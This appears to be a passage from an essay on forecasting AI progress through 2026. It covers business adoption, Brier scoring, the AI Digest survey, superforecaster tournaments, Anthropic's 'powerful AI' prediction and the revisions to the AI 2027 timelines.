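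Users disagree about how serious the problem is. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. That would help explain why Astra scored so far below Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's tasks while matching it on the index. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a better experience with Fable 5.2. Its author asked the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. This took a good deal of initiative, but the idea is only good if customers pay for the service.

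The author calls the model "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that for most people, using a computer is only part of the job.

### Whether firms are slow to use what they have

A third view is that AI is already good enough for much more work than companies give it. After Mythos Preview's record, Faster, Please! argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a higher score alone wouldn't persuade companies to hand work over.

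About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60%. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. Firms in every industry can buy the same models, so something other than the models must explain why some industries use AI more. One possible reason is that programming is easier to check than most work.

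In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit, the same share as in the previous survey. This suggests that few companies went from no effect to some effect during a year in which test scores rose rapidly. The benefits may still have grown, because a company whose gain rose from $10,000 to $10 million would count once in each survey.

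Even in software firms, which adopted AI early, much of the gain doesn't reach customers. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, the whole release takes 77% as long, so the team can make 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. To gain more, the firm would have to speed up the other work, either by reorganising it or by using AI that can do it too. Some of the extra coding may also be work that nobody needed, and reorganising wouldn't make it useful.

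### Telling the explanations apart

A firm can test the reliability explanation by running an agent five times on each of its past jobs. If most jobs have at least one acceptable result but few have five, the agent can do the work but not consistently. The firm may still be able to use it now, provided that checking several attempts per job doesn't take too much effort. If all five attempts fail in the same way, more attempts won't help.

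The agent may be failing because it can't work out what the firm wants. To test this, the firm could have an experienced employee add every unstated expectation to the brief, then run the job again. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval's professional tasks when researchers shortened its instructions, so fuller briefs probably help. But writing them takes time, which adds to the cost of using the AI. If the agent still fails with a full brief, it probably lacks either a skill or judgement that nobody can write down.

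To test for slow adoption, the firm could mix AI work with its employees' work and have the usual manager decide what to accept without knowing who produced it. If the manager accepts most of the AI's work and the firm still assigns those jobs to people, the model's ability isn't the obstacle. Researchers could also follow firms that keep using the same model. If those firms' gains keep growing after the first year, the growth would have to come from the firms learning to use it.

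The obstacles seem to differ between jobs. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for Epoch AI's results, because its staff study AI for a living and automated their chart-making once a model could do it. Adoption is probably a larger part of the problem for the freelance projects, where people judged 41.3% of the best model's work as good as a professional's. That model was released in November, and few clients will have changed how they buy work to make use of it.

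How a firm should adjust a projected date depends on the obstacle. If the obstacle is reliability, the firm can use the time horizon at a higher success rate, as in the table. If it is judgement, METR's time horizons are a poor basis for any date, and the firm should rerun its own trial whenever a major model comes out. If it is the firm's own organisation, a better model won't remove it, but the firm can start making changes early. For example, a firm that needs six months to change how it assigns and reviews work, and expects AI to reach the required success rate in July 2027, should begin in January 2027.

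## Scoring past forecasts

Anyone can get one forecast right by luck. To find out whether a way of forecasting works, people have to score many forecasts by the same rule. For yes-or-no questions, the usual rule is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened scores 0.04, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

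A good average score requires both calibration and what *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is calibrated and scores 0.21 on average. Another forecaster can identify half the days as certain to stay dry, and says 0% for those and 60% for the rest. This forecaster is also calibrated but gets a better average score of 0.12.

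For quantities such as revenue, forecasters compare the prediction with the outcome, preferably as a ratio if the quantity grows exponentially. If they gave ranges, they also count how many contain the outcome. About 80% of a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain it, and if only half do, the forecaster was overconfident. A forecaster can also give ranges that contain every outcome but are too wide to be useful.

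These scores don't show how hard the questions were. Scorers should therefore compare the forecasts with a simple baseline on the same questions, such as a forecast of no change or a trend line extended from past results. If a forecaster misses by 10 points on average and the trend line would have missed by an average of 8, the forecaster's judgement made the prediction worse.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

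Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives some results from Epoch AI's analysis. Some rows have two starting values because OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering.

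| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
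| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the later starting values would have missed by about 30. The forecasters improved least on the no-change forecast for SWE-bench, where their forecast was 7 points too high and the no-change forecast would have been 9 points too low.

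The near-perfect RE-Bench forecast was partly luck. It was compared with Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. The explanations people gave suggest that the Cybench forecast was low because some judged the test hard without extrapolating from its past scores, and others expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

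The revenue forecast was too low by $14 billion, or nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated figure explains about $6 billion of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold.

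Forecasts of other effects were also poor. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The median forecaster also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' risk in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts therefore have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much about skill.

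Epoch AI thinks people forecast benchmarks better than real-world effects because they had more good data to extrapolate. A benchmark also has fixed rules and a maximum score, which limits how wrong a forecast can be. Nobody could have overestimated SWE-bench by more than about 19 points, whereas revenue has no maximum. Effects also depend on people's decisions. Even if forecasters had known exactly how capable the 2025 models would be, they would still have had to guess how many customers would pay for them and how OpenAI would rate their risks.

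### A forecast revised after a month

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, came third in that survey. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated almost every benchmark and had forecast revenue of only about $17 billion. She also made the January 2026 forecast, mentioned earlier, that METR's longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

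The next month, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, she wrote in a second Planned Obsolescence post that her forecast was much too low and that she now guessed more than 100 hours. One of her reasons was that very long tasks tend to break into shorter ones. A project that takes one person six months may be little more than a series of tasks that each take a week or two. An agent that could do those tasks reliably, with other agents to coordinate the work, might manage projects of almost any length.

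METR's November results, at about 40 hours, are at the top of her original range. At METR's usual pace of progress, her original guess of 24 hours was about three months too slow, but her revised guess of 100 hours would be more than five months too fast. A new model could still double the record before 31 December, and her revised guess was for tasks like those in METR's old suite, while the new suite has more open-ended ones. But on the evidence so far, she overcorrected in response to a single result that she described as very noisy.

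### Expert panels and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people whose forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, have been unusually accurate. The name originally meant the top 2% of participants in a tournament run by an American intelligence agency, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Forecasters have done badly on AI. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest on AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated progress, and outcomes fell at the far upper end of the ranges they had thought possible. The experts were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

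A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants, both superforecasters and experts in the subjects it covered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
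| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. But the superforecasters' caution helped them on a question about carbon removal. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

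Individuals in both groups failed to beat either a no-change forecast or a trend line. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend line. Many of the questions were about rare events or slowly changing quantities, which simple rules predict well, so these results don't show that a trend line would have won on the AI questions alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude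 Mythos Preview.

Extending the trend would have given a better forecast than the panel's. Its forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR first reported in 2025. From 2023 to April 2026, the horizon doubled every 129 days, which would give about 6 hours by the end of 2026. The panel also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030 (experts) or 2028 (superforecasters). Extending Mythos Preview's result at 129 days per doubling gives October 2026 for the same milestone.

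The same experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, if it comes this century, and superforecasters gave 2047. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's underestimates of benchmark progress are only weak evidence for moving those dates earlier. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast benchmarks about as well as those who expected them sooner. Someone can predict test scores accurately and still think that tests leave out most of what a job requires.

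### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected the Nobel-level "powerful AI" described in Amodei's essay to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published later that year, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes the prediction to mean, at a minimum, AI that can do virtually all AI research without people. He will count it as false if AI clearly can't do that by the start of July 2027.

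Greenblatt put the chance at about 6%, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives, while his will be 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does. A single miss at 50% would be weak evidence about Anthropic's judgement, so he also worked out what would have to happen before powerful AI arrived. His timeline specifies the length of engineering tasks inside an AI company that AI would complete more often than not. To compare these lengths with METR's results, he suggested halving METR's 50% horizon, because real work is harder for AI than METR's tasks.

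| Date | Task length the timeline requires | Half of METR's longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | One day | 6 hours (Opus 4.6) |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | 9 hours (Mythos Preview) |
| September 2026 | Many months | 20 hours (leading models, November) |

The prediction will very probably fail. Progress was close to the timeline in March but has since fallen far behind. Unreleased models were perhaps two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, which is far too little to close the gap. AI now meets part of Anthropic's description, since it can prove theorems that no person had proved. But OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, so they are far from doing all of its research.

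Greenblatt's own baseline was too slow. By his reading of METR's trend, the 50% horizon would reach 16 hours and the 80% horizon 3 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview passed both in April of that year. He was right to doubt Anthropic's date, but a firm that planned around his baseline would have expected these horizons about eight months too late.

### How the AI 2027 dates moved

The AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when writing began.

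In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Most of the change came from correcting the old model rather than from new evidence. AI Futures Project attributes about two years of a five-year shift to lowering its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it had a bug. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about a year, as did counting the compute that experiments need. Changes to other settings added the last year.

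About three months later, the dates moved back toward the present. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new median forecasts for when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. Kokotajlo's went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling every four months or so, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought AI would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier.

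An update in mid-2026 made the dates slightly earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, up from about 65% in the previous update. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the group had dropped some older predictions from the calculation. The group is also grading its own work, though it does list its misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened, and it greatly overestimated how many Americans would name AI as a top concern in polls.

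The update also says the forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. That makes them harder to score, because if governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

Greenblatt's views reversed in a similar way. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress so far in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 then exceeded his expectations, and Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. Forecasts should change with new evidence, and two reversals don't prove overreaction, but readers shouldn't give much weight to a one-year shift in such a date.

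### Which way forecasts miss

Forecasting errors on AI capabilities and revenue have mostly been underestimates. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. For example, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, but Greenblatt judged soon afterwards that it wasn't.

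Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving one of the seven, or substantially helping to, by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

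Revenue forecasts were too low, even those made by people who expected rapid progress. AI 2027 projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd's comparison probably overstates the bias, because he scored many forecasts before their deadlines. A forecast of 32% on a test by the end of 2026 is clearly too low if a model scores 40% in 2025, but no one can show that a forecast is too high until its deadline passes. For example, Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 is too high, but it can't count as a miss until January 2027. The AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem, since all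 its questions had reached their deadlines, and its benchmark errors were smaller and less one-sided.

Todd traces his own low forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected scores in percentage points. If a score rises from 2% to 10% in a year, adding another 8 points gives 18% the next year, but multiplying the odds by the same factor again gives 38%. Near the top of a test, it is easy to forecast too high instead. Some people in the AI Digest survey expected SWE-bench to go quickly to about 90%, as tests often do once scores start climbing, but the score reached only 80.9%.

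Forecasts about how society would respond have more often been too high. Forecasters expected more public concern than polls have found, and AI 2027 predicted a faster reaction from China than has occurred. But Todd finds that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Better records of AI's effects would give forecasters more to extrapolate from. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second AI Digest survey, which covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, and adds questions on how much AI speeds up work. The survey's results are due after the end of December.
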